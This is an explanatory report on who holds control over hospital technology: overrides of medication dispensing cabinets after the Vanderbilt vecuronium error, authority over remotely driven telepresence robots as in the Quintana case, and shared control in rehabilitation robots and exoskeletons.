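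Prosecutors argued that Vaught had circumvented the hospital's safeguards by switching the cabinet to override, while other nurses replied that many hospitals routinely use overrides to get drugs quickly (KFF Health News, *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*). Vaught maintained that Vanderbilt had encouraged overrides. The hospital had problems with its cabinets in 2017, but Patient Safety Solutions writes that staff had apparently resolved them before Murphey's death. The inspection report doesn't establish how often other nurses on the unit used the override, so it doesn't show whether Vaught's conduct was unusual.

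ISMP opposed the prosecution. It argued that the same mistake could have happened at many other hospitals, and that criminal charges would discourage staff from reporting errors. It also warned against "severity bias", judging people by the harm that resulted instead of by how they behaved. A nurse who took the wrong vial but noticed the mistake at the bedside would have made the same choice at the cabinet, and probably nobody would have prosecuted her.

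The case against Vaught is stronger for what she did after the override than for the override itself. She told the nursing board that she had been "complacent" and "distracted" and had not double-checked the drug. Reading the name on the vial would have prevented the death, whatever the cabinet's settings. But the hospital had put vecuronium on the list of drugs that nurses could take by override, so she did not bypass a hospital restriction merely by using the override.

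### How often do staff override cabinets?

Hospitals have no national standard for an acceptable override rate, according to *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets*, a study at a Saudi hospital. Rates are also hard to compare because they depend on what counts as an override. In a cabinet with profiles, an override means taking a drug that isn't on the patient's list. Some cabinets, mostly in outpatient clinics, don't use profiles, so every removal looks like an override. A hospital with many such cabinets could report a high rate even if its nurses were careful.

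The evidence about why staff use overrides is more consistent. Paterson, Manning and Schmidt (2022), in *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides*, found that staff in one children's emergency department often used overrides when no emergency required a drug immediately. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on cabinets, reports the same problem in several studies and mentions queues at the cabinet, too little training and confusion about when an override is allowed.

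Some overrides are never matched to an order. Drug Topics' *Toolkit to Evaluates Automated Dispensing Station Overrides* describes a system of five American hospitals that aimed to link 40% of its overrides to orders at first, and 75% later. These targets suggest that most overrides had no linked order when the project began, though an order may still have existed for many of them. Linking would have shown that the vecuronium at Vanderbilt had no order, but a review the next day would have been too late to help Murphey.

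Firmer figures on how people respond to frequent warnings come from research on prescribing software, not medication cabinets. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In one of the studies, prescribers overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Because most overrides were appropriate, the few dangerous ones are harder to notice.

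Hospitals would not necessarily be safer without cabinets. *Advancing Safe Medication Practices with Automated Dispensing Cabinets* reviews research in operating rooms and anaesthesia, where four of the five studies that measured errors found significant reductions after hospitals introduced cabinets. In one study, errors in giving medicines fell from 11.9% with manual carts to 7.3% with cabinets.

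But a cabinet may prevent errors in dispensing drugs without preventing errors in giving them. *Reducing Medication Errors by Adopting Automatic Dispensing Cabinets in Critical Care Units* compares similar periods before and after cabinets arrived on wards with 116 beds. Reported dispensing errors fell from eight to none, while reported errors in giving drugs rose from 17 to 22. These numbers are too small to show that the cabinets caused the rise, and staff may not have reported every error.

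### Five letters instead of two

The simplest fix is to require more letters in a search, so that fewer drugs appear. After the Vanderbilt case became public, ISMP recommended at least five. *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (Kelman, 2022) reports at least seven later cases in which staff typed three letters or fewer and then gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. One again involved Versed and vecuronium. In another, a nurse typed three letters and took ketorolac, a painkiller that can cause bleeding, instead of the anaesthetic ketamine, and the patient needed treatment for bleeding. Hospitals don't have to report most such mix-ups, so the true number is probably much higher.

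*Minimize Med Errors With Safe ADC Use*, from Hospital Pharmacist's Letter, reports that staff once took verapamil, a heart drug, by override and gave it to an agitated patient instead of Versed. A three-letter search would have separated Versed from vecuronium, but not from verapamil. A five-letter search would separate all three. ISMP's former president told Kelman that searching by five letters would almost entirely eliminate these errors, because few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five letters. ISMP still recommends five letters, though it has since received reports of errors with five-letter searches.

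Manufacturers let hospitals decline the change. In 2020 Omnicell, one of the two main manufacturers, added a five-letter search but left it off by default. BD, the other, raised its minimum to three letters in 2019 and in 2022 was planning to make five the default, though hospitals could turn that off.

A children's hospital system in Dallas tested the five-letter search with nurses on its wards before introducing it. In simulated withdrawals, nurses took 11 seconds on average to complete an override, and 65% needed no help with spelling (American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*). The rest preferred to ask a colleague, who might not know the spelling either. The hospital added common synonyms to the search and exempted anaesthesia carts. The test suggests that five letters are practical for most searches, but it didn't measure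 whether fewer patients received the wrong drug.

### Shorter lists, warnings and second checks

Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list in March 2018 but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug. Its staff judged that patients who urgently needed rocuronium faced a greater risk from not having it than from a mix-up. Nurses now had to search for "PARA" instead of the drug's name to find any paralysing drug by override. This is a clever restriction because a nurse looking for a sedative is unlikely to type "PARA" by accident, and the drugs are still quick to find when they are needed.

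The hospital also introduced a check by a second person for paralysing drugs and a new warning that the drug stops breathing and the patient must be on a ventilator. ISMP recommends also making the nurse enter why she needs the drug and confirm that the patient is or will be ventilated, which would make her think about what the drug does before taking it. But ISMP acknowledges that some cabinets can't block access even if her answer shows that she has selected the wrong drug.

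A second person can help only by checking independently. If Vaught had asked a colleague to confirm "Versed for the scan", the colleague might have just agreed. ISMP wants the second person to compare the drug, strength, patient and reason with the electronic order where one is available. That check could have caught the error, because there was an order for midazolam.

Much of Vanderbilt's plan still relied on people remembering to do the right thing. *Analysis of an Academic Medical Center's Corrective Action Plan* (Stolte, Siwy and colleagues, 2024) compared the plan with ISMP's ranking of safety measures by likely effectiveness. It classed 76% of the plan's actions as low-leverage, 16% as medium and 8% as high. These percentages count a training course the same as a change to the cabinet, and they don't measure how many errors the plan prevented. They do show that the hospital changed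 instructions more often than it changed nurses' working conditions.

### When the rules are too tight

A cabinet that blocks access to a drug can also harm a patient. Someone who can't breathe, for example, may need a drug before anyone has time to type an order. *Medication Overrides Pose Much Higher Level of Risk* notes that emergency departments put some drugs on override so that staff can take them for any patient at any time, without a written order or a pharmacist's review.

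Requiring nurses to type the first five letters of a drug's name is a sensible safeguard, but it can block the right drug. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, told Kelman that she couldn't find Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, in a cabinet because she had left out the hyphen when she searched. She tried the generic name, then called the pharmacy, which couldn't find it either. After almost 20 minutes she took the drug from an old unpowered cart that the hospital kept for power cuts. The patient didn't need it urgently, but Lehner said the delay would have been unacceptable in an emergency. At Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, nurses lost time misspelling tranexamic acid, which helps blood to clot. The chain posted the correct spelling and kept the five-letter rule.

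Staff also get around the rules in ways that don't count as overrides. A 2005 article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes nurses who opened cabinets with the "inventory" function, which was meant for counting stock. Others took more doses than one patient needed, or took drugs for several patients while the cabinet was open. If a hospital tightens its override rules and then counts fewer overrides, staff may just be using these workarounds instead.

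In veterans' hospitals, some cabinets without profiles ask for a patient's details but don't check them against a list of real patients. Staff can enter "John Doe" or the name of a room, and some cabinets accept the code "Floor Stock". VA OIG estimated that staff removed certain high-risk drugs under such entries 23,500 times in the 2024 financial year. Hospitals could not fully account for 10,900 of these removals (46%). They couldn't rule out that someone stole the drugs or gave them to the wrong patients, though the figures don't show that either happened.

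Staff said generic entries were more efficient or convenient. Of 137 local policies and procedures, 121 had no process for monitoring generic entries. The inspectors accepted that staff sometimes need a drug too quickly to enter a name, and recommended routine monitoring instead of a ban.

### What should a robot check?

A ward robot with a locked drawer could repeat the Vanderbilt error. Suppose a nurse who is allowed to override the drawer asks for a sedative by its brand name. The robot finds no match, she overrides it, and it offers her a paralysing drug. Checks of her login, role and override permission would confirm that she may take the drug, but not that her patient needs it.

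The robot should therefore compare the drug with the order even during an override. If the system has an order for midazolam and the nurse selects vecuronium, the robot could name both drugs and ask her which she wants. It should recognise both brand and generic names, and scan the barcode on the vial before opening the drawer. In an emergency there may be no order, so the robot could show the drug's full name and main danger, such as "stops breathing", and let the nurse confirm.

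As with the adrenaline at bed 9, an override should lift only the rule that is blocking the task. When Vaught couldn't find one drug, the cabinet gave her access to others that nobody had ordered for Murphey. A robot that can't find "Versed" should first suggest midazolam, its generic name, from the patient's own list.

Staff stop reading warnings they see every day, so the robot shouldn't show the same red box for a late delivery as for a drug that can stop a patient's breathing. The hospital also needs a way to open the drawer by hand when the software fails. Otherwise, nurses will keep their own supply of drugs where the robot can't check it.

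## Who is in charge when a clinician operates the robot from elsewhere?

A physician who drives a telepresence robot may be at home and sees only what its camera shows. The physician usually outranks the nurse in the room and controls most of the visit, but the nurse can see more of the patient and can stop the robot by hand. A patient who wants the robot stopped often has to ask one of them.

### A remote visit, step by step

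Vita is a telepresence robot from the American company Teladoc Health. The company's *Provider Access Software for Windows User Guide*, last updated in January 2023, explains how a clinician uses it. A neurologist who wants to see a patient at night from home, for example, needs an account that both the company and the hospital have approved. She logs in, finds the robot in a list, and double-clicks its name to connect.

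Once connected, the remote clinician can steer the robot with a mouse, or choose a destination and let it drive itself. She can turn and zoom its camera, change its volume and invite an interpreter. When she leaves, she can end the visit for everyone or hand it over to another clinician. Her login shows that she is allowed to use the robot, but a hospital would need a further check that she is allowed to see the patient in front of it.

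A setting called Patient Privacy Mode holds back the video until the people in the room say they are ready. It is off by default. Even when it is on, the clinician clicks the button that starts the video, so the clinician can start it even if a patient says "not yet."

The table adds the controls on the devices themselves, from Teladoc Health's *Vita Quick Reference Guide* (2021) and *Lite V3 Quick Reference Guide* (2021). The Lite V3 is a cart that staff wheel to the bed.

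| Step | Remote clinician | Someone beside the device |
|---|---|---|
| Start the video | Double-clicks the device's name | Doesn't have to agree, by default |
| Drive | Steers Vita or picks a destination | Presses Vita's emergency stop, or its chest screen during automatic driving |
| Use the camera | Turns and zooms it | Can block the video on the Lite V3 |
| Set the volume | Adjusts it on screen | Turns the knobs on Vita |
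| End the visit | Clicks "Disconnect" | Can press "Disconnect" on the Lite V3 |

None of these controls is specifically for the patient. She could press the buttons if she could reach them, but Mount Sinai's *ICU Tele-Intensivist Supervision Tip Sheet* (2020) tells staff to put a similar device four to five feet away, at the foot of the bed. Vita's emergency stop disables only the robot's movement, so a patient who pressed it might still be on camera.

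Some hospital video systems give people in the room more say, though they use tablets instead of robots. In Memorial Sloan Kettering's *How to Answer a Video Call in Your Hospital Room*, the patient's iPad shows the caller's name and buttons marked "Accept" and "Decline". In the *Caregility Telerounding Staff Workflow* (2021) from Houston Methodist in Texas, tablets don't answer automatically, and staff can mute the microphone or camera. In its *Caregility Telerounding Workflows* (2023), either staff or the patient can answer a call from a clinician's phone. In *TeleRounding with Care.ai* (2025), which covers a newer system, Houston Methodist asks clinicians to work closely with the bedside team before calling a room.

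Letting a clinician connect before anyone answers can be useful, because a patient having a stroke may be unable to press "Accept" and her nurse may have both hands full. On ordinary rounds, though, the robot could wait for an answer. The hospital could treat connecting without one as break-glass (emergency override) access, so that the clinician gives a reason and someone reviews it later.

### The doctor on Ernest Quintana's screen

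Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old with chronic lung disease, entered a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, on 3 March 2019, for the third time in 15 days. His family understood that he did not have long to live, according to a New York Times report excerpted in KFF Health News' *Robotic surgery is widely used for cancer patients*.

The following evening his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was alone with him in intensive care when a nurse said that a doctor would be making his rounds. A machine rolled in with a physician on its screen. Wilharm thought the visit was routine, but the physician told Quintana that his results were back and that he had no lung left to work with. When she asked about hospice care at home, the physician said he doubted that Quintana would get home.

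The machine was on Quintana's right, where his hearing was poor, and could not reach his left side. According to CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019), Wilharm had to repeat the news to him herself, and he died the next day.

His daughter Catherine, who had just left his bedside, said such news should come from "a human being and not a machine". She didn't oppose the technology and thought it suited more casual medical information, but she said she had received no notice that the hospital used it this way, according to CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*. MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019) adds that Wilharm didn't recognise the physician and that the nurse in the room stayed silent.

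Kaiser objected to the word "robot". It described the visit as a live conversation with a physician, and said that a nurse or another physician is always in the room to explain the technology. The visit followed earlier in-person visits and was not used to deliver the initial diagnosis. Kaiser said the system gives a small hospital access to a critical care specialist at any hour, but it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

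The two accounts are largely compatible. The family already knew that Quintana was dying, but Wilharm did not expect to hear that evening that he might never go home. The accounts differ more on what a patient has to agree to. The family's complaint implies that consent to a video conversation is separate from consent to treatment, and that it depends on the subject. Someone who would happily discuss a change of tablets by video may not want to be told that way that he is dying.

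Kaiser's statement implies that video is just another way the hospital delivers care, so staff should explain it but don't need separate consent. Explaining what a machine is for doesn't give the patient a choice about using it. Neither account mentions anyone asking Quintana whether he wanted to hear his results through it.

Steve Pantilat, who led palliative medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, defended video visits in general, though he didn't know the details of this one. He said they can be warm and intimate, and that not every doctor who delivers bad news in person is compassionate. That is a good reason to offer a video visit, but the patient can still decline it.

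The nurse could have asked, "The specialist has your scan results. Would you like to talk on the screen now, or wait until your daughter is back?" She would have needed to know beforehand what the physician planned to say. At night, a small hospital may have only poor alternatives to the screen, and a breathless patient may need a decision about morphine soon. If he refuses the screen, a doctor on site could sit with him while the specialist advises by phone. The record should then show that he declined a video visit, because "refused consultation" would suggest he had also turned down the care.

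### Trials of robotic rounds

The early trials tested visits with much less at stake. In a trial published in 2004, Ellison and colleagues randomly assigned 85 urology patients to three groups. One group had the usual daily bedside round, another had an extra robotic visit each day, and the third had a robotic visit in place of the bedside round on the second day after surgery. *The Effect of Perioperative E-Health Interventions on the Postoperative Course*, a review of trials, reports that the main measure was patients' satisfaction with their care two weeks after discharge.

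This trial and a second one by the same group found high satisfaction and no clinical downsides, but both studied only patients who had had selected urological procedures. *Telepresence Robots at the Urology and Emergency Department* summarises both trials and also cites a study by Oh and colleagues, which found markedly lower satisfaction with robotic rounds. Its own pilot survey didn't select patients by procedure. In 87% of encounters, urologists judged that they had not needed to be physically present. Patients were willing to use the robot again, but the 87% doesn't show how many would have preferred a doctor in the room.

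The results may also leave out people who dislike robots. In Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues' *Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems* (2021), researchers invited 51 patients to be evaluated through a mobile robot and give their opinions. Ten did not consent and one dropped out because of technical problems. The satisfaction ratings came from the remaining 40, all of whom had agreed to try the robot.

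In intensive care, the clearest benefit is speed. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, reports that in one comparison physicians took an average of 9.2 minutes to respond face to face to a page when they used a robot, against 218 minutes with conventional care. For patients with too little blood flow to the brain, the times were 7.9 and 152 minutes. In another comparison, physicians made an average of 5.3 changes to treatment when they did rounds by robot and 1.3 by telephone. A physician who can see the patient probably notices more to act on, though more changes aren't necessarily better.

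The evidence on survival is weaker. The review describes one study as showing a 25% fall in mortality, but 5 of 42 patients died with robotic rounds and 6 of 37 with conventional ones, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.75). The review also lists a study with 59% lower mortality, so the results are mixed.

Bedside staff do much of the work in a remote visit. At Mount Sinai, they unplug the device, wheel it to the bed, set its height, improve the lighting, reduce the noise, lock the wheels and wait for the physician. Under UNM Health's *Quick Start Guide* in New Mexico, they also enter the patient's details, call an operator, assist the remote practitioner and return the device afterwards. A self-propelled robot removes some of these jobs. In newborn intensive care, according to *Remote Patient Monitoring and Telemedicine in Neonatal and Pediatric Settings*, specialists steer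 the robot from a distance while working with nurses on site. But to listen to a baby's heart through a digital stethoscope, the specialist still needs someone to hold it to the baby's chest.

### When the operator is called away

Colleagues may interrupt a physician while she is operating a robot remotely. *Robot, Uninterrupted* (Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) examines what the robot should do with a patient when that happens. Twelve emergency physicians used an online simulation of Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, to give a patient an ultrasound scan. The researchers had filmed the robot beside a patient simulator, and the screen changed as if the physicians were driving the robot.

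A researcher playing a colleague interrupted each physician three times. All 12 took a call from a bone specialist who would soon be unavailable, and 11 attended to a patient whose blood pressure had suddenly dropped. Only three stopped to discharge a stable patient.

When participants turned away, they could have the robot continue the task, answer simple questions, forward the patient's questions or do nothing. Of the nine who left while interviewing the patient, eight wanted the robot to continue with a standard set of questions. One participant thought leaving it idle would waste time. Participants also wanted the patient to know whether the robot was acting by itself or under someone's control.

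Matsumoto and colleagues don't say who should prevail if the robot's remote operator and a person beside it disagree over what it should do, and their study didn't include such a dispute. They do discuss what patients might ask of the robot while the operator is busy. Giving a patient a glass of water could delay an anaesthetic, and lowering the bed could make it harder for some patients to breathe. An aggressive patient who asks for his bag might have a weapon in it, but he also has a right to his own property. The researchers say the robot would need to understand such situations or check with a clinician, but they leave open what it should do about the bag.

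Asking the patient's nurse would be better than checking with the remote physician, which would interrupt her again while she is dealing with another patient's falling blood pressure. When the operator turns away, the person at the bedside should also be able to take control of the robot's movements, and the operator should have to ask for control back. The robot might continue with its questions in the meantime, but it shouldn't start an ultrasound scan. Nurses might see this differently from physicians, and the study included neither nurses nor patients.

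### Who can stop a remote physician?

A physician who operates the robot from home has the same authority over treatment as she would on site, including what to prescribe. But "drive to the left of the bed" isn't a clinical order, and her rank doesn't help her see what is there. The person in the room should decide whether the robot may move, film or stay. If a nurse there stops the robot, the physician can ask why and, if necessary, give advice by phone.

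Teladoc's guide makes the driver responsible for the Vita robot's safe operation and warns that the robot's sensors may miss stairs. Teladoc's software also lets the driver override the sensors that prevent collisions by holding down a second mouse button. This "nudge mode" lets Vita push open a door or move an obstacle at limited speed, but the obstacle could be a visitor's foot just below the camera's view. A hospital could require someone beside the robot to agree before a remote driver uses nudge mode, since that person can see what the robot is about to push.

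A nurse also can't stop the robot right away by unplugging it, because it keeps running on its battery. Vita runs for four or five hours this way, and the device in UNM Health's guide runs for two. UNM Health also tells staff never to power off the device or move its camera by hand, so that it is always ready for use. A nurse who has learned these rules may hesitate when a patient asks to end the doctor's visit. Staff need to know which button ends a visit and that they are allowed to press it.

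This is harder when the person on the screen is the nurse's boss. *Telemedicine Implementation in COVID-19 ICU* describes an Israeli hospital where the unit's director and specialists supervised junior doctors and nurses in the contaminated zone from a control room. They could move the robot and talk to staff face to face without wearing protective equipment. The medical director said, "It is as if you are in the room." A nurse who paused the camera while she washed a patient would also have shut out her supervisor. A hospital should therefore agree in advance that staff may pause the camera, or staff will leave it on.

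### Lost connections, roommates and visitors

A connection can fail while a physician is explaining a scan. Teladoc warns clinicians not to use its devices for anything that depends on uninterrupted communication, and tells them to have a tested backup. For a visit like Quintana's, the backup should include a telephone and a person who already knows what the physician was going to say. If the robot was moving when the connection failed, it should stop safely and not drive again until someone beside it agrees, because the furniture or the patient may have moved while the physician couldn't see.

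Remote visits also involve people who never agreed to them. A robot on its way to bed 9 may film the patient in bed 8, whose visitors may then overhear the diagnosis of the patient in bed 9. Vita's privacy handset can keep the physician's words private, but the patient's answers remain audible. The robot could keep its camera pointed at the floor ahead until it reached the right bed, and staff could draw a curtain.

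When a clinician records through a Teladoc device, its screen displays the word "Recording", but the clinician can switch this notice off. A roommate in the background would then have no way of knowing they were being recorded. Since the notice protects everyone in view, the clinician shouldn't be able to remove it. The software encrypts saved recordings by default, which limits who can watch them later, but the clinician should still ask permission before recording.

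Several people may use one device remotely at the same time. Teladoc's "virtual sitter" is a hospital employee who watches several rooms for safety and can speak to patients or sound an alarm. Teladoc Health says a sitter can do this while a virtual nurse is using the same device. The sitter can hide the video for privacy, and a virtual nurse can turn off a device's privacy mode, according to a separate Teladoc Health guide. A patient who asks the nurse on the screen to stop watching therefore also needs to know whether a sitter is still watching.

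### Remote hands

A robot with arms lets the remote operator touch the patient as well as see her. An early remote-controlled nursing robot at Duke University, built to protect staff from infection, completed about 60% of its preset tasks in a simulation laboratory and took 20 times as long as a nurse, according to *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses*.

In 2023 a Finnish hospital tried Välkky, a remote-controlled robot with a head, arms and fingers, on a working neurology ward. Nurses operated it using virtual reality headsets and joysticks. For *Välkky’s voyage on to a hospital ward* (2024), Nettleton, Brown and colleagues observed the training, held three focus groups and interviewed six nurse operators, two managers and one patient. Five other patients had agreed to an interview but couldn't give one, mostly because they became too ill, went home or needed a procedure.

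One operator said that concentrating on the camera and the robot's surroundings distracted her from what was happening to the patient. Another said the robot couldn't touch a patient delicately enough. When one nurse operates the robot and another stands at the bed, they can't settle a disagreement by rank. The nurse at the bed should be able to stop the arm, because she can see the patient wince and isn't busy steering.

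The 2026 trial of ALTER-EGO, the two-armed robot in Milan, involves staff and up to 40 patients with ALS, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. In a simulated home, a physician examines a patient through the robot by asking her to perform movements. A physiotherapist and a nurse use it to show patients and caregivers how to work equipment such as breathing machines and lifts. On the ward, the robot is also meant to carry small items and give reminders on its own.

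The registration states that patients "are not direct operators of the robot". They can give feedback on it, and its software monitors speech for words such as "pain", "help" and "thirst" so that it can alert staff. Alerting staff is a sensible response to "thirst" because ALS can make swallowing dangerous. But the microphone may also pick up visitors' conversations.

The trial requires patients' informed consent and excludes those with moderate or severe cognitive impairment. That makes consent easier to obtain than on an ordinary ward, where the robot would also encounter people who couldn't give it. The planned measures include the robot's ease of use, staff workload, patients' satisfaction and any harm, but not what happens when a patient wants the robot to stop and the clinician wants to continue.

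The pilot was still under way in November 2026, in Milan and at a second hospital in Montescano, according to La Provincia Pavese's *Un robot in ospedale*. One possible job for the robot is handing small weights to a physiotherapist. The Star notes that nurses also pick up signs of how a patient is doing when they hand out medicine. A clinician operating the robot's hands remotely could watch for some of those signs, but might not notice that the patient's skin is cold.

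## Who controls a rehabilitation robot, the patient or the therapist?

When a clinician drives a robot remotely, the patient can find out who is moving it. But on a rehabilitation robot, the patient, the therapist and the software may all shape the same step, which engineers call shared control. Nobody gives a separate command for each part of the step, so who has authority depends on how hard the robot pushes when the patient moves differently from the plan.

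A therapy arm holds the hand or forearm of a patient, such as someone who has had a stroke, and helps them reach. A walking exoskeleton is a motorised frame that fits along the legs and bends the hips and knees. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the patient is usually strapped to the machine, while the therapist stands nearby or at most touches it. A patient in an exoskeleton has to move with it and can't push it away as they could a delivery robot.

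Control has three layers:

- **The therapist** chooses the exercise and sets limits, such as how far the knee may bend.
- **The controller**, the software that runs the motors, calculates how much force to add at each moment.
- **The patient** supplies effort and intent, by starting a movement, pushing harder or giving up.

The patient, therapist and robot can share control in different ways. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2024) is the consolidated edition of IEC 80601-2-78, the international safety standard for rehabilitation robots. One of its diagrams shows control by the patient and robot, and another shows control by the patient, robot and operator, who is typically a therapist. In a third, the patient and robot share control while the operator adjusts it.

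### A spring that pulls towards the path

Most controllers that assist a movement work like a damped spring between the limb and a desired path, according to Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*. Many add a free zone around the path, or "deadband", in which the robot gives no help. In its simplest form, the force *F* towards the path is:

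**F = 0 when e ≤ d**

**F = K(e − d) + Bv when e > d**

- *e* is the limb's distance from the path.
- *d* is the distance from the path to the edge of the free zone.
- *K* is the stiffness of the spring, so a larger *K* means a stronger pull for the same distance.
- *B* is the damping, which slows the movement and prevents the limb from bouncing.
- *v* is the speed at which the limb is moving away from the path. It is negative when the limb is coming back.

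Suppose a patient's hand is 5 cm off the path, the free zone extends 2 cm, and *K* is 200 newtons per metre. If the distance isn't changing, the robot pulls with 200 × 0.03 = 6 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up 600 grams. If the hand is returning at 10 cm a second and *B* is 20 newton-seconds per metre, the pull drops to 4 newtons.

The free zone around the robot's programmed path and the stiffness *K* determine in advance how much control the patient has. Inside the zone she can move as she likes. Outside it, the higher *K* is, the harder it is for her to depart from the path. Whoever chooses the path also has authority over how she moves. Designers usually base it on how unimpaired people move or on a recording of a therapist guiding the limb. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found no rigorous evidence that a normal path is best for recovery, yet the robot will pull against a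 patient who has found her own way of walking.

### Help that fades

Patients tend to do less when a robot does more, which researchers call slacking. In one study that Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer cite, people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy in a stiffly controlled walking robot than when therapists helped them by hand. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model that could explain slacking without assuming laziness. In this model, people adapt their movements to keep both error and effort low, so they save effort when a robot corrects their errors.

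Assist-as-needed control tries to prevent this by raising help after an error and otherwise letting it decay. *An Adaptive and Hybrid End-Point/Joint Impedance Controller for Lower Limb Exoskeletons* gives a common form of the rule, here in simpler notation:

**P′ = γP + g × f(e)**

- *P* is the help in this repetition, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *P′* is the help in the next one.
- *e* is the error in this repetition.
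- *f(e)* converts the error to a number from 0 to 1, and can count small errors as zero.
- *g* is the gain, which sets how strongly an error raises the help.
- *γ* is the forgetting factor, the share of the present help that carries over. If it is 0.8, help shrinks by a fifth each time unless an error tops it up.

*P* can set the stiffness of the spring or some other kind of help. Suppose Omar, who is recovering from a stroke, is lifting his arm to a shelf, and *P* is the share of the lifting force the robot supplies. If his share and the robot's add up to less than 1, his arm stops short in proportion, and *f(e)* is this shortfall. Let *g* be 1 and *γ* be 0.8.

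| Repetition | Omar's effort | Robot's help | Shortfall | Help next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.20 |

Omar takes back control by working harder. By the fifth repetition he supplies 80% of the force he needs, and the robot provides about half as much help as at the start, although neither he nor the therapist has changed a setting.

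Now suppose that his effort falls instead. The next table compares a controller that never forgets (*γ* = 1) with the one above.

| Repetition | Omar's effort | Help, γ = 1 | Shortfall, γ = 1 | Help, γ = 0.8 | Shortfall, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
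| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

Without forgetting, Omar's arm gets within 10% of the target every time, although he is doing almost nothing by the end. If he then stops trying altogether, the robot does all the lifting from the seventh repetition onwards. With *γ* at 0.8, the robot's help levels off at 0.83, so his arm stops just short of the shelf if he makes no effort. This doesn't force him to work, but he can see from the shortfall that he has stopped trying.

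A therapist who watches only the error could easily miss the change when *γ* is 1. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026) describe the same problem in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*. The robot makes up for the patient's lost effort, so the error stays small and the loss is hidden. Their controller for arm robots separately adjusts the robot's help and its response to the patient's participation.

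Help can also fade too fast. If Omar can manage only 0.40 however hard he tries, he falls 10% short each time with a *γ* of 0.8 and 27% short with a *γ* of 0.2. The larger shortfall may discourage him from trying. One stroke patient told Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer's group, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

### Who should set the difficulty?

A therapist can set the difficulty directly. On T-WREX, an arm support without motors, the therapist adds or removes elastic bands to change how much of the arm's weight the device carries. The therapist can consider pain, mood and last week's session, but may not notice a change from one repetition to the next.

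Patients can have more control if the robot responds to electrical signals from their muscles. In one version, the robot adds force in proportion to the signal, so the patient chooses the movement and the robot compensates for weakness. In another, the robot helps only after the patient has made enough effort to trigger it. The patient controls when the movement starts, but can make a brief effort and then let the robot do the rest.

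Software can adapt the difficulty after every repetition, as in Omar's case. An adaptive program for the therapy arm MIT-MANUS did this with the equivalent of *γ* = 1. Patients who used it improved more than earlier patients whose assistance had not adapted. But the two groups weren't randomised, so other differences could explain the result.

The other trials in Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer's review offer only indirect evidence about who should decide, and they all date from 2009 or earlier. Two compared Lokomat, a robot that moves patients' legs on a treadmill, with hands-on help from therapists for people with long-standing strokes. Walking speed and the time patients could spend on one leg improved substantially more with therapists' help. A third found no significant difference between Lokomat plus ordinary therapy and ordinary therapy alone. These results favour keeping therapists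 involved, but hands-on help differs from Lokomat training in many ways besides who sets the difficulty.

The same is true of motivation. In one comparison, patients strongly preferred weight support to traditional tabletop exercises, and it reduced their impairment slightly more. They may have liked being able to move freely, or just found the supported exercises more interesting. In a trial of MIT-MANUS, recovery did not differ significantly between patients the robot helped and patients it resisted, so making an exercise harder isn't necessarily better.

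### A therapist in a second exoskeleton

Recent work gives the therapist control during the step itself. In *Therapist-Exoskeleton-Patient Interaction for Gait Therapy* (2025), Küçüktabak, Short and colleagues put a therapist and a patient in separate exoskeletons, facing each other. Software linked their hips and knees with virtual springs and dampers. When the therapist bent her knee further, the patient felt a pull to do the same, and the therapist felt the patient's resistance.

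The link can pull harder on one person than the other because the researchers could set its stiffness separately for each. They used 49 to 64 newton-metres per radian for patients and 25 to 64 for the therapist. If the stiffness is 60 for the patient and 30 for the therapist, and their knees are 10 degrees (0.17 radians) apart, the link turns the patient's knee towards the therapist's with about 10 newton-metres of torque, and the therapist's towards the patient's with about 5. Both people influence the step, but the therapist influences it more.

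Eight people with chronic stroke tried this method on one day and conventional therapy on another, in random order. In the conventional session, the therapist sat and moved the patient's legs by hand. Each session included 30 minutes on a treadmill at 0.2 metres per second.

| Average result | Linked exoskeletons | Therapist's hands | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length, weaker leg | 31.7 cm | 23.0 cm | Yes |
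| Area the weaker ankle moved through | 221.9 cm² | 44.9 cm² | Yes |
| Heart rate, as a share of the maximum for their age | 60.4% | 55.7% | No |
| Effort as patients rated it, from 6 to 20 | 12.2 | 11.4 | No |
| Found the training valuable, out of 7 | 7.0 | 6.6 | No |
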